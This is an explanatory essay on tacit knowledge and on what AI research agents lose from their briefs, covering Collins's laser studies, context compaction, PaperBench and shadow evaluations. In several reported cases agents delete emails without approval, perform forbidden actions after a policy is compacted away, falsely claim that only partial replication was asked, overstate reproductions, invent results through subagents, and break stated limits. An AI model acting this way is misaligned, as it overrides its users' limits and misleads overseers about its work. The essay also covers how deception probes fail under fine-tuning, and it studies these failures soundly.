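# Context and Tacit Knowledge in Handing Research Tasks to AI

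## What is handed over with a research task

In delegated research, a delegator hands part of a project to a recipient, who does it and returns a result. The recipient may be a student, a contractor, a colleague in another laboratory or an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter to do a job. The research brief is everything the delegator gives the recipient at the start: instructions, files, examples and rules. Delegators nearly always know more about the task than they put in the brief, and philosophers and sociologists of science were studying this unstated knowledge decades before language models existed.

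Suppose an AI safety researcher sends an agent a one-line request to "check whether the deception probe still works after fine-tuning." A probe is a small classifier that scores a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer) for some property, here whether the model is deceiving its user. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data. The agent has the code, the old probe and the fine-tuned models, and it could start at once.

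She knows several things that she did not type. Her team must decide by Friday whether it can keep using the probe to guard its models once customers use the fine-tuned versions. Only the two models the company serves matter; a third, much smaller one is in a test folder for debugging. The team would accept a drop of a hundredth in the probe's score but would reject the probe if the score fell by a tenth. A colleague retrained the probe on the new models last month and it worked, so the team doesn't need that result again. The team is also saving 400 labelled transcripts for a final audit, and nobody may use them before then.

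### Purpose, constraint and unstated standard

The purpose of a task is what the result is for, including the decision or next step that depends on it. Here that is Friday's decision. A constraint is a limit on how the recipient may do the work, such as budget, time, permitted data or forbidden actions. The rule about the 400 transcripts is a constraint. An unstated standard is a test that the delegator will apply to the result but has not written down. The tenth of a point is one until she types it. An agent can do everything she asked for in her request and still fail on all three.

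Take purpose. "Still works" has two readings, and they give opposite answers. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, froze them, and tested them again after various updates to the models. He scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). After fine-tuning, between 43 and 54 percent of the frozen probes lost at least 0.05, depending on the method. But probes that he retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss. So an agent that retrains the probe can truthfully report that it works, and an agent that leaves it alone can truthfully report that it often doesn't. Only the purpose settles which answer she needs: the frozen probe is the one on guard. (Duan's four probes looked for things like harmful requests and private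 data, none of them for deception, so his percentages may not carry over to hers.)

The right measurement also depends on the purpose of the task. A monitor that watches customer traffic must raise very few false alarms. Across all of Duan's updates, the median AUC of the probe for high-stakes situations fell by a negligible 0.014, but the share of true cases it caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points. The kind of deception to test for depends on the purpose too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single probe improved AUC over the baseline by 0.032, while using the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108.

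The constraint is easier to break than it looks. If an agent finds that the frozen probe is failing, it might recalibrate the probe on the 400 labelled transcripts. The probe would improve and the report would be accurate, but the team could no longer use those transcripts as an audit set.

Whether a case counts as a failure depends on the unstated standard. Duan set two cut-offs before his full run. Roughly half the fine-tuned cases fail if the standard is a loss of 0.05 or more, but fewer than 14 percent fail if it is a final AUC under 0.70. The median loss under the most common fine-tuning method was 0.037, so an agent that reported only the median could call the result a mild decline. All of these are honest summaries of the same data. The researcher who made the request may have a further test in mind if she knows how probes tend to break. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*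 (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed, unless their training data already varied in style. An agent could therefore fulfill her request with a near-perfect score on familiar text and still not convince her that the probe works.

### Knowledge that people use and do not tell

Haste explains some of what she left out, but some of what researchers know is hard to write down. Knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and in some cases cannot, is usually called tacit knowledge. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that people can pick out a face they know from a million others without being able to say how.

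Polanyi's earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the examples of riding a bicycle and swimming. The rider relies on many small cues while attending to something else. If she turns her whole attention to one cue, it loses the meaning it had as part of the ride, which is why, on Polanyi's account, she can use it but not report it. A researcher who glances at a plot of probe scores and feels that something is off is in much the same position. She is relying on the hundred earlier plots that make this one look wrong, while attending only to this one.

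*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that the "cannot" in Polanyi's slogan is vague. It could mean that nobody can put the knowledge into words now, or that nobody ever could. The sociologist Harry Collins, who began in the 1970s by studying scientists trying to copy a laser, addresses this vagueness in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) by sorting tacit knowledge into three kinds according to how hard it is to make explicit.

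Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could have shared but didn't. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason". Sometimes people keep secrets. More often, among people on friendly terms, they don't realize that the other person needs to be told, which Collins calls mismatched saliences. Nearly everything on the researcher's list is relational tacit knowledge.

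Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks it can be explained in principle, because Polanyi gave a formula for how sharply a rider must turn at a given speed and tilt. No human can ride by that formula, but a robot with fast reactions might. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's success is a fact about the task and leaves the human rider's knowledge as tacit as before. That seems right about knowledge, but a delegator mostly wants to know whether somebody can do the job from a written account, so Collins's emphasis on the task is more useful to her. Bodily skill hardly matters for an agent that runs code on activations, though it would matter in a chemistry laboratory.

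Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals pick it up by living there. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still pass. Collins says nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee".

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them granted that it was professionally done, but they chose not to study it further because they had never heard of the journal or the author, because of something in the style, and because their field had long ago stopped paying attention to that sort of anti-relativity argument. Physicists learn to judge this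 way mostly by talking to each other in small closed groups, and language models learn from writing, so Collins and Thorne conclude that models lack this judgement. They allow that a model might happen to pick up similar criteria from written sources. The models they questioned date from 2025. Their argument is strongest for new research, which has been discussed but not yet written up in papers.

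A longer brief can convey relational knowledge, "at least a bit at a time", as Collins puts it, but only the bits that the writer thinks of. It can also convey samples of collective knowledge, in the form of past results that she accepted or rejected, with her reasons. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, recommends a few varied, typical examples over a long list of special cases. No amount of text guarantees that the recipient can go on from the examples to a case that none of them covers. Collins also notes that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who experiences them. A delegator who struggles to put something into words therefore can't conclude that it is impossible to express, and often the difficulty is that nobody has asked her the right question.

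### How an AI agent receives and loses a task

An agent gets general knowledge from training, such as what a probe is, what AUC measures and how people tend to report it. Its knowledge of the particular project has to come through the context window, the limited amount of text that a language model can consider at once. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the window already holds a lot before the user types anything, including a file of project instructions, notes from memory and the names of the available tools.

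An agent can also use tools to open files, run code and search, and the results go into its context window. This can make up for some of what a delegator left out. Anthropic notes that folder structures and file names give hints about purpose. The agent in the example might therefore work out from the test folder that the small model is only there for debugging, but it will not learn about Friday's meeting that way.

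The context window of many current Claude models holds a million tokens (word fragments), more than most projects would fill in a day. But models recall and use information less reliably as the text around it grows, which engineers call context rot. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported accuracy losses of 13.9 to 85 percent even with all the relevant information still present. Developers therefore tend to shorten the text well before the window is full, commonly through compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation so far and the agent continues from the summary.

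Whether an instruction survives compaction depends on where the delegator put it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reloads the main project instructions after a compaction and re-reads up to five recently changed files. Rules attached to particular folders enter the conversation when the agent opens a file there, so they are summarised with the rest of it. If the researcher wrote the rule about the 400 transcripts in the main instruction file, it is reloaded word for word. If she typed it into the chat, it survives only if the summary includes it.

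Work also crosses task boundaries, the points at which it passes from one person, agent or session to another. A session is one continuous conversation with an agent, and by default a new one starts without the old one's history. A lead agent, one that divides up a task, can pass parts of it to subagents, each with its own context window. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, a subagent gets its own standing instructions, the project instruction file, its tools and a prompt written by the lead agent, but not the conversation between the lead agent and the user. The lead agent therefore has to identify anything the researcher mentioned in that conversation that the subagent needs, and pass it on.

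### Never said, lost, or out of reach

When a result fails a standard the delegator cares about, either she never stated the standard, she stated it but the recipient did not fully retain it, or the recipient retained it fully but could not act on it.

If she has left a standard unstated, the remedy is to get her to state it. Telling her to write more helps only a little, because different things stand out to her and to the recipient, so she doesn't know which of the things she knows the recipient lacks. Questions from the recipient help, and so does a read-back, in which the recipient restates the task in its own words and she corrects it before work starts. If the agent replies that it will retrain the probe and report the new score, she will spot the problem in seconds.

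Loss is by now the best measured of the three. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. It obeyed until compaction removed the instruction. When the user then asked it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compactors kept on average only 17 percent of users' constraints on the first paper's test suite. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a milder loss on long autonomous tasks, where about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction and two in three after the tenth. These figures differ widely, so the rate of loss evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

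The studies agree that compaction loses rules more readily than goals. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the goal and the progress survived because the agent could re-read its files, but the rules were lost because they existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent that has lost the rule about the audit transcripts will still know that it is testing a probe, and it will not notice that the rule is missing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that what stays depends on what the summariser judges salient at that moment, and that nobody can detect the errors from the summary alone. Collins's mismatch therefore applies to the summariser as well as to the delegator.

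Caveats can be lost in the same way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, agents condensing their stored memories could keep a claim but drop the limits on its use. For example, "the probe held up on the debugging model, but don't rely on it for the others" might be shortened to "the probe held up."

A longer brief is a poor remedy here because the extra text fills the context window and brings on the next compaction sooner. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, extracting the constraints and pinning them outside the summary preserved most of them. Just saving a copy may not be enough. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, saving the whole earlier conversation to a file did not consistently beat an ordinary summary.

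The remaining case is a standard that is communicated in full but has no effect. Collins and Thorne describe models that were given a famous puzzle with one detail changed in the prompt. The change made the usual answer nonsense, but the models gave it anyway. An instruction to flag anything that looks like an artefact can fail in the same way if the recipient lacks the community's sense of what an artefact looks like. The remedy is to change who does the step or to replace the judgement with a measurement the recipient can make.

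Context rot falls between loss and inability, since the text is still there but the model makes less and less use of it. It is one likely source of instruction drift, an agent's growing failure over a long run to follow rules it was given at the start. A drifting agent, one that has lost a rule and one that could never apply it all look alike from outside. *Governance Decay* (2026) separates them with a comparison across seven families of models. It found that agents that reliably refused a forbidden action while the policy was in the window performed it after compaction had removed the policy. They were able to comply, so the failure came from losing the policy. A delegator can run the same check on a single failure by putting the rule back in the context and repeating the step. If the agent now gets it right, the rule needs a safer place; if not, she can stop rewording the rule and do that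 step herself.

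## Rebuilding an experiment from its written account

A published paper is the most careful brief that scientists normally write. They spend months on it, referees point out what is missing, and in principle a stranger can repeat the work from it. If one group can hand a research task to another through writing alone, a published paper should be enough.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. Physicists had been raising the gas pressure in lasers to get more power, but above a certain pressure the electric discharge that drives the laser tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the discharge across the beam instead of along it. Their laser was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000,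 much of it for things a laser laboratory would already own. Somebody who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced seven British laboratories that by the summer of 1971 had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. The laboratories had access to a note in *New Scientist*, a journal article from June 1970, preprints, internal reports and a growing number of later papers. Several people had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded. The laboratories that learned how to build one had visited or telephoned somebody with a working laser, or taken in a person who had worked on one. Of the twelve transfers of know-how Collins mapped, four involved somebody moving for a long stay.

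Collins later gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* of what a visitor might pick up. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how long the wire between them is. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. The lead would be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a rapid change in current) too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had been to another laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode on a complicated metal frame, and would have built one too.

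The electrodes caused the opposite problem. One laboratory received equations for their shape, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the first laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000. The equations were correct, but nobody had explained how little the exact shape mattered. A longer brief can make this kind of failure more likely, because a recipient who gets an exact formula will reasonably assume that it calls for exact work.

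The people with working lasers often couldn't have written a better account, because they didn't understand the device themselves. One builder told Collins he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed.

The failures in this study show that the published articles were inadequate, but they leave open whether a franker article would have been enough, because the laboratories deliberately withheld some information. The university laboratories felt that they were competing, and a common tactic was to answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and Collins thought that the early articles did little more than claim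 priority. He grants that somebody might yet succeed using only published accounts, and that a new experimental field suits his argument unusually well. Pinch (2013) has since questioned some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them.

A fairer test was just beginning when Collins wrote. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. Members of an American laboratory set out to follow it, and began by phoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call they switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite.

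### Five reasons why knowledge stays unspoken

In another case from physics, more of the technique had been published. Physicists who design gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time when struck, which they measure by its quality factor, or Q. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Several Western universities tried to match them, but none came close until the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed the Glasgow group that did.

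The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times how fast the ringing dies away. Nearly every mistake drains energy from the crystal and makes the measured Q too low. Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The group then tried twenty suspensions on a crystal Checkhov had left behind, until he looked in his notebooks and told them it wasn't as good as he had said. He came back the next summer with another crystal, and after a further week they measured a Q above 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the result at Stanford without any of the Russians present.

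Collins drew from this episode five reasons why such knowledge stays out of print, a more detailed list than the three kinds of tacit knowledge he proposed later. One is concealed knowledge, which an experimenter keeps back on purpose or has no room to publish. Mismatched salience was already on this list, and it probably covers two things the Glasgow group learned only by watching Checkhov. He hung his crystals on very short threads, which are less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal and drain its energy, and he pumped the chamber only partway down for exploratory runs. The Glasgow group had been using long threads, like those in a full-size detector, and pumping for two and a half hours every time.

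Ostensive knowledge is what a person can show but not describe. Unrecognised knowledge is a habit whose importance nobody has noticed, and a visitor can pick it up without either side realising. The last reason is what Collins calls uncognised or uncognisable knowledge, such as native speakers' knowledge of their grammar. He thinks none of it passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the same broad scientific language.

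Two of the crucial details had been in print since 1985. The Moscow physicists had written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. The same book had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, though a reader could easily take it for a schematic. Here the recipients' problem was acting on what they could read. With too much grease the crystal wobbles, with too little the thread sticks and slips, and no vocabulary exists for the amount in between. (One of Checkhov's methods was to run the thread across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow notebooks duly record whose skin grease went into which run.)

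The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value when several runs in a morning agreed on it, whereas Checkhov would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. By convention, scientists leave such difficulties out of papers because they look like weakness. Collins suggests adding a few lines on how hard the experiment was. His invented example is a result that first took 17 months and about 165 runs, and now takes around seven runs for each new sample. Someone repeating the experiment would then know not to give up after three runs.

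### PaperBench and what papers leave out

Machine-learning experiments consist almost entirely of code and data, so they help show how much of the difficulty of rebuilding an experiment from its written account comes from physical equipment. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) from OpenAI, tested AI agents on 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. For each paper, an agent had to write all the code from scratch, including a single script that regenerates the results. It could browse the web but not look at the paper's original code. The researchers then ran the script on a fresh machine and graded the output.

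To grade the work, they wrote a rubric for each paper together with one of its authors, which took weeks per paper. The agent never sees the rubric. Each rubric is a tree that starts from something like "the core contributions have been reproduced" and splits until each leaf is a yes-or-no requirement. One leaf requires the code to rescale a reward to between 0 and 1 and sort it into 32 bins. The rubrics have 8,316 leaves in all, and each leaf checks whether the code is right, whether it ran, or whether the result matches the paper's. Each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it.

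The same conversations with authors produced an addendum that clears up ambiguities in each paper and marks some parts as out of scope. Every agent received the addendum along with the paper, so the scores don't show how much it helped. Starace and colleagues had also filtered out papers too vague to replicate. PaperBench therefore tests the written account under favourable conditions, with a detailed paper and some of the author's answers.

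The best agent in the main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0 percent, and OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2 percent, though these scores are now out of date. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6 percent. Most of the agents stopped early, usually claiming, falsely, that their instructions called for only a partial replication. When the researchers prevented the agents from stopping early and told them to work one step at a time, o1's average rose to 24.4 percent, but Claude's fell to 16.1 percent.

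In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 8,921 of these rubric requirements, from 23 papers, against the text of each paper. Only 45.4 percent of the requirements were fully specified, and only 37.3 percent of those about writing code. Missing hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training starts, made up 26.2 percent of all the gaps. A competent reader can fill many of the gaps with an ordinary choice, but most of these papers had passed the filter for sufficient detail, so the typical paper probably leaves out more.

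### With the authors' code and without it

If researchers release their code, most of those omissions stop mattering. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. The agents had the code, the data and a short introductory file, but no instructions for installing or running anything. The best agent solved every task, and several others solved 97.4 percent. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, two agents solved them all.

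These projects were easier than most because they all came from a platform that hosts research code already known to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear selection bias, and notes that in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data. Scores also depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and prompts. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9 percent in one scaffold and 51.3 percent in another. Agents failed most often because they computed the wrong quantity.

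*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a less selective sample of 100 papers from a major 2025 conference, grouped by what their authors had released. For each paper, the agent had to reproduce one central number, chosen in advance, within a set tolerance. The agent received the number but not the configuration of the experiment behind it. A separate model audited the logs because agents' own reports are unreliable. Where code, data and the trained model's weights were available, the best agent reproduced 41 percent of the papers. The best rate was 27 percent without the weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15 percent without the code.

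Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so these rates probably understate what the strongest agents of 2026 can do. That omission and the easier projects in Nadgir and colleagues' study may partly explain why 41 percent is so far below the latter's results. The comparison between groups is also imperfect, because the papers without code are different papers and may be harder. Still, all four agents did worst without code. Together they succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts without it and 60 of 268 with it. Computing time wasn't the obstacle, since the average failed attempt used only 29 percent of its allowance.

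Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring what happens when somebody supplies the missing details. They designed a research package to hold what papers leave out: every setting with the reason for it, the raw results behind each claim, and a record of the failed attempts. Agents with the package answered 93.7 percent of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4 percent for agents given the paper and its code. Success at reproducing the research rose much less, from 57.4 to 64.4 percent. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but the pattern suggests that many of the remaining failures come from agents that have the information and fail to use it.

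### Which of Collins's reasons survive

Authors can still conceal details by choosing what to release, but once they release the code, they can hardly hide a setting that the program uses. Of the 687 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues' classifier could fully verify, 33 percent came with code, data and weights, and 13 percent came without code.

Unrecognised knowledge travels far better in computing than it did in physics. If a researcher's habit affects the result, and the habit is in the script, anyone who runs the script repeats it, even if neither of them has ever noticed it. The laser builders needed a visit for that, and even a visit might not do. One British group made what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up. In RECLAIM, 58 of the 73 successful runs started from the authors' own main program, against 160 of 299 failed ones. (Part of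 that difference just repeats the finding that papers without code are harder.)

Ostensive knowledge mostly disappears, since an agent can open the configuration file and read the exact value. Agents still need what the Glasgow researchers called patience, which is knowing how much checking a result needs before anyone should believe it. The most common mistake in RECLAIM, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method and never check any part of it against the numbers in the paper. All the agents had those numbers, and the ones that succeeded in rebuilding a method checked against them before spending computing time on it. A delegator can turn some of this patience into an instruction by naming an intermediate value that the recipient must match before going on.

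She can also follow Collins's suggestion and describe how hard the work was, but that has a drawback. On five open-ended tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the record of earlier failures sped agents up but could also keep a capable agent from going beyond what had already been tried. The banister rail is a similar case, since a recipient who had never seen the equations might have tried one sooner.

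Mismatched salience is still largely a problem, and much of it now concerns what surrounds the code. For MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest agent in RECLAIM, five of the eight build failures on papers with everything released happened because a software package had no prebuilt version for the processors in the researchers' cluster. An author is about as unlikely to mention the type of processor as a laser builder was to mention the length of a lead. On seven papers, the released files gave a different setting from the paper. An agent that finds both can't tell which one the authors meant, so it needs to ask them or try each.

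Uncognisable knowledge is harder to judge, because benchmark designers make many of the relevant decisions before the agent starts: which number supports the paper's claim, how close a result must come to it, and how much each requirement counts. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid. Agents don't have to choose the criteria themselves, so a high score shows only that they can meet criteria someone else has set.

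### What models already know from training

The obvious objection to the comparison with physics is that language models, unlike the laser builders, aren't new to their craft. A model has been trained on vast amounts of code and many papers, and probably on many of the arguments in which programmers explain their tricks. If a paper omits the learning rate, the model can pick a sensible one, much as an experienced student would. Collins's own work gives this some support, since the number of visits a laser laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had.

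Nadgir and colleagues' results also support the objection. Their agents got other people's research code to run nearly every time without instructions, which used to be the kind of skill newcomers learned from colleagues. In RECLAIM, the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got past one of the missing packages by rebuilding it from source. So a delegator can probably leave general craft out of a brief when the task is ordinary and the agent is good.

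Training can teach a model the usual choices, but a project may have made an unusual one that its paper omits. All four models in RECLAIM came out after the papers they had to reproduce and may have trained on some of the released code, yet without the code to hand the best of them reproduced fewer than one paper in six. Memorised code would also inflate the scores on papers that have it, so the true gap between scores with and without code may be smaller. The human experts in PaperBench also fell well short of half marks, despite having general research skills and the author's clarifications.

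When an agent fills a gap with the usual choice and that choice is wrong, it still gets a number most of the time. The laser builders could tell they had made a mistake because their laser didn't work, and they knew to phone for help. An agent's own assessment of its result is little help. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed to have reproduced 43 papers and the auditor confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27. Nadgir and colleagues' agents succeeded in 93 percent of repeated runs but reported an average confidence of 32 percent, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. A delegator who wants to know which gaps her agent filled therefore has to ask it to list the choices it made that the brief didn't settle.

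She may then have to answer some questions, as the laser laboratories did. For *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) released the follow-up prompts they gave their agent as well as the initial ones. If she keeps her own follow-ups, she will have a fair record of what her first brief left out. Some misses will still go unexplained. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent carried out the method faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance. No human had repeated those experiments on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was a mistake by the agent, chance variation or an error in the paper.

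## Two unpublished research questions given to AI agents

When an agent replicates a published paper, someone else has already chosen the question, designed the experiments and decided which result counts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the question and left it the other choices. In their method, called a shadow evaluation, they take the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, have an agent work on it for several days without seeing the paper, and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's write-up as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

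This is close to ordinary delegation. The same people write the brief and judge the result, so one can compare the brief with their later complaints.

### What the authors put in the briefs

Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper came from a group that included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute. Language models tend to settle into stable patterns of behaviour, or personas. The group asked whether it is possible to break these down into traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They explained why this matters for safety and why existing methods fall short, then listed what the agent should produce: a method for shifting behaviour through the weights, evidence on whether the traits are independent and can be combined, and at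 least one test on a behaviour the agent hadn't trained for.

The TabPFN paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and others, is about prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are models that make predictions from tables of data. A PFN reads a set of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows in a single pass. If the new rows come from a different population, its accuracy can fall without warning. The authors asked for a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy is "materially worse" and stays quiet when the data have changed harmlessly. Their brief was the more detailed of the two. They named the existing kinds of detector and what is wrong with each, and listed four features of PFNs that a new detector could use. They also required the contribution to rest on something specific to PFNs, so an idea that worked just as well on an ordinary classifier wouldn't count.

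Both briefs contained a purpose and a list of requirements. The authors deliberately gave no hint of which paths were promising, and the agents did not see the authors' methods or findings. Neither brief specified what data would be good enough or how large a drop in accuracy would be "material".

A real delegator would rarely say so little and would at least mention what she had already tried. Nguyen knew from experience that the signals the agent went on to test inside the PFN don't work, but the agent's brief didn't include this, and he wrote it down only in his review.

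### Six days and $3,000

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several companies. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for graphics processors (GPUs) to run experiments, a Linux machine and access to the open web. It could start subagents, keep a research log, and check its remaining money and time at any point. Kirgis and colleagues told each agent that it was writing for NeurIPS and that reviewers would use a NeurIPS rubric, and they limited the length of the paper and the abstract.

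Each agent could get feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The strongest of the tools, refine.ink, costs $60 per review, and each agent had enough credit for one.

In pilot runs, the agents had committed to an approach too soon, so the researchers didn't let an agent start writing its paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that the agent had explored enough.

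The researchers intervened three times. First, a bug in OpenClaw kept crashing the session, so they changed the scaffold to reset it after each crash and leave the agent a brief message describing the error and directing it to its project files. The scaffold did this 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and each time the agent lost some of the context it had built up. Second, they extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer marked "Weak Reject". Third, they asked for a rewrite because the prose was very hard to understand.

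### Two rejections

Africa gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject. Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject, and ticked the box for "absolutely certain".

In the Personas run, the agent picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), fine-tuned models on text typical of each, and scored each trait mainly by how many of the model's words came from a list for that trait. Africa objected that the traits looked hand-picked. He also thought the measure might be circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. The agent used few training texts and gave little reason for choosing them. In its headline result, it conceded that changing the weights was no better than steering the activations once the two methods had equal capacity, and Africa wondered what changing the weights was for.

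In the TabPFN run, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed a detector that uses only the model's output. Nguyen recognised the detector as either one published method or a fraction of another. It beat two established detectors on synthetic data, but its AUC fell from 0.76 there to 0.60 on real shifts. It also broke the condition in the brief, because nothing about it was specific to PFNs.

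Both papers were hard to read. They also ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The agent's Personas paper had no data plots in its main text and cited 16 works, whereas the authors' own paper had 15 visualisations and cited 52.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fetched reviews from their email accounts, and worked out that four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing. No agent got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, though nine of the eleven coauthors who answered that question in Kirgis and colleagues' survey before the runs had expected this. The two reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. Africa also found one result significant: a model fine-tuned on the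 style of misaligned answers took on the style without becoming misaligned.

The agents were also honest. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the lead agent caught every case. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Nguyen rejected the paper but commended its honesty.

### Rules the agents had and broke

Some of the failures occurred even though the agents had the information they needed. Kirgis and colleagues had stated the page limit, the abstract limit and the exploration rule, and the agents acknowledged the exploration rule early on. Both final papers exceeded both length limits, and one agent never used its refine.ink credit. The researchers call this instruction drift and attribute it to context rot and compaction over a multi-day project.

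That explanation fits the page limit well. Counting nine pages takes no research judgement, and an agent that can repair a GPU machine can surely do it. By the time the agent finished the paper, it was probably paying little attention to the rule or no longer had it in context.

It fits the exploration rule less well. The Personas agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and comparing three methods. It tested one, saw some positive results, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours, which is early in a six-day run for a rule to fade. The rule also allowed exploration to end once a subagent declared it sufficient. If that happened, the agent followed the letter of the rule but lacked a sense of how much exploration is enough. The TabPFN agent explored into the second day but still committed to its headline finding 40 hours ahead of its own schedule.

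Context lost in session resets was probably not the main cause of the failures. The TabPFN agent went through nearly three times as many resets as the Personas agent, yet the two failed in the same ways and wrote papers of similar quality. This comparison can't rule out ordinary compaction, which is separate from resets, as the main cause.

The repeat of the TabPFN task is a better test because it comes close to putting a lost rule back and repeating the step. Kirgis and colleagues ran the task again with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and put nearly all the instructions in one file that the agent read on every turn. The new agent still ran experiments too small to settle anything, made no novel contribution, and handed in misformatted figures and no appendices. Rereading the instructions didn't give it the judgement it needed. But the model and the scaffold both changed, and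 there was only one run, so the repeat can't show whether Opus 4.8 would have kept to nine pages if it had read the limit on every turn.

### Budgets left over and budgets burned

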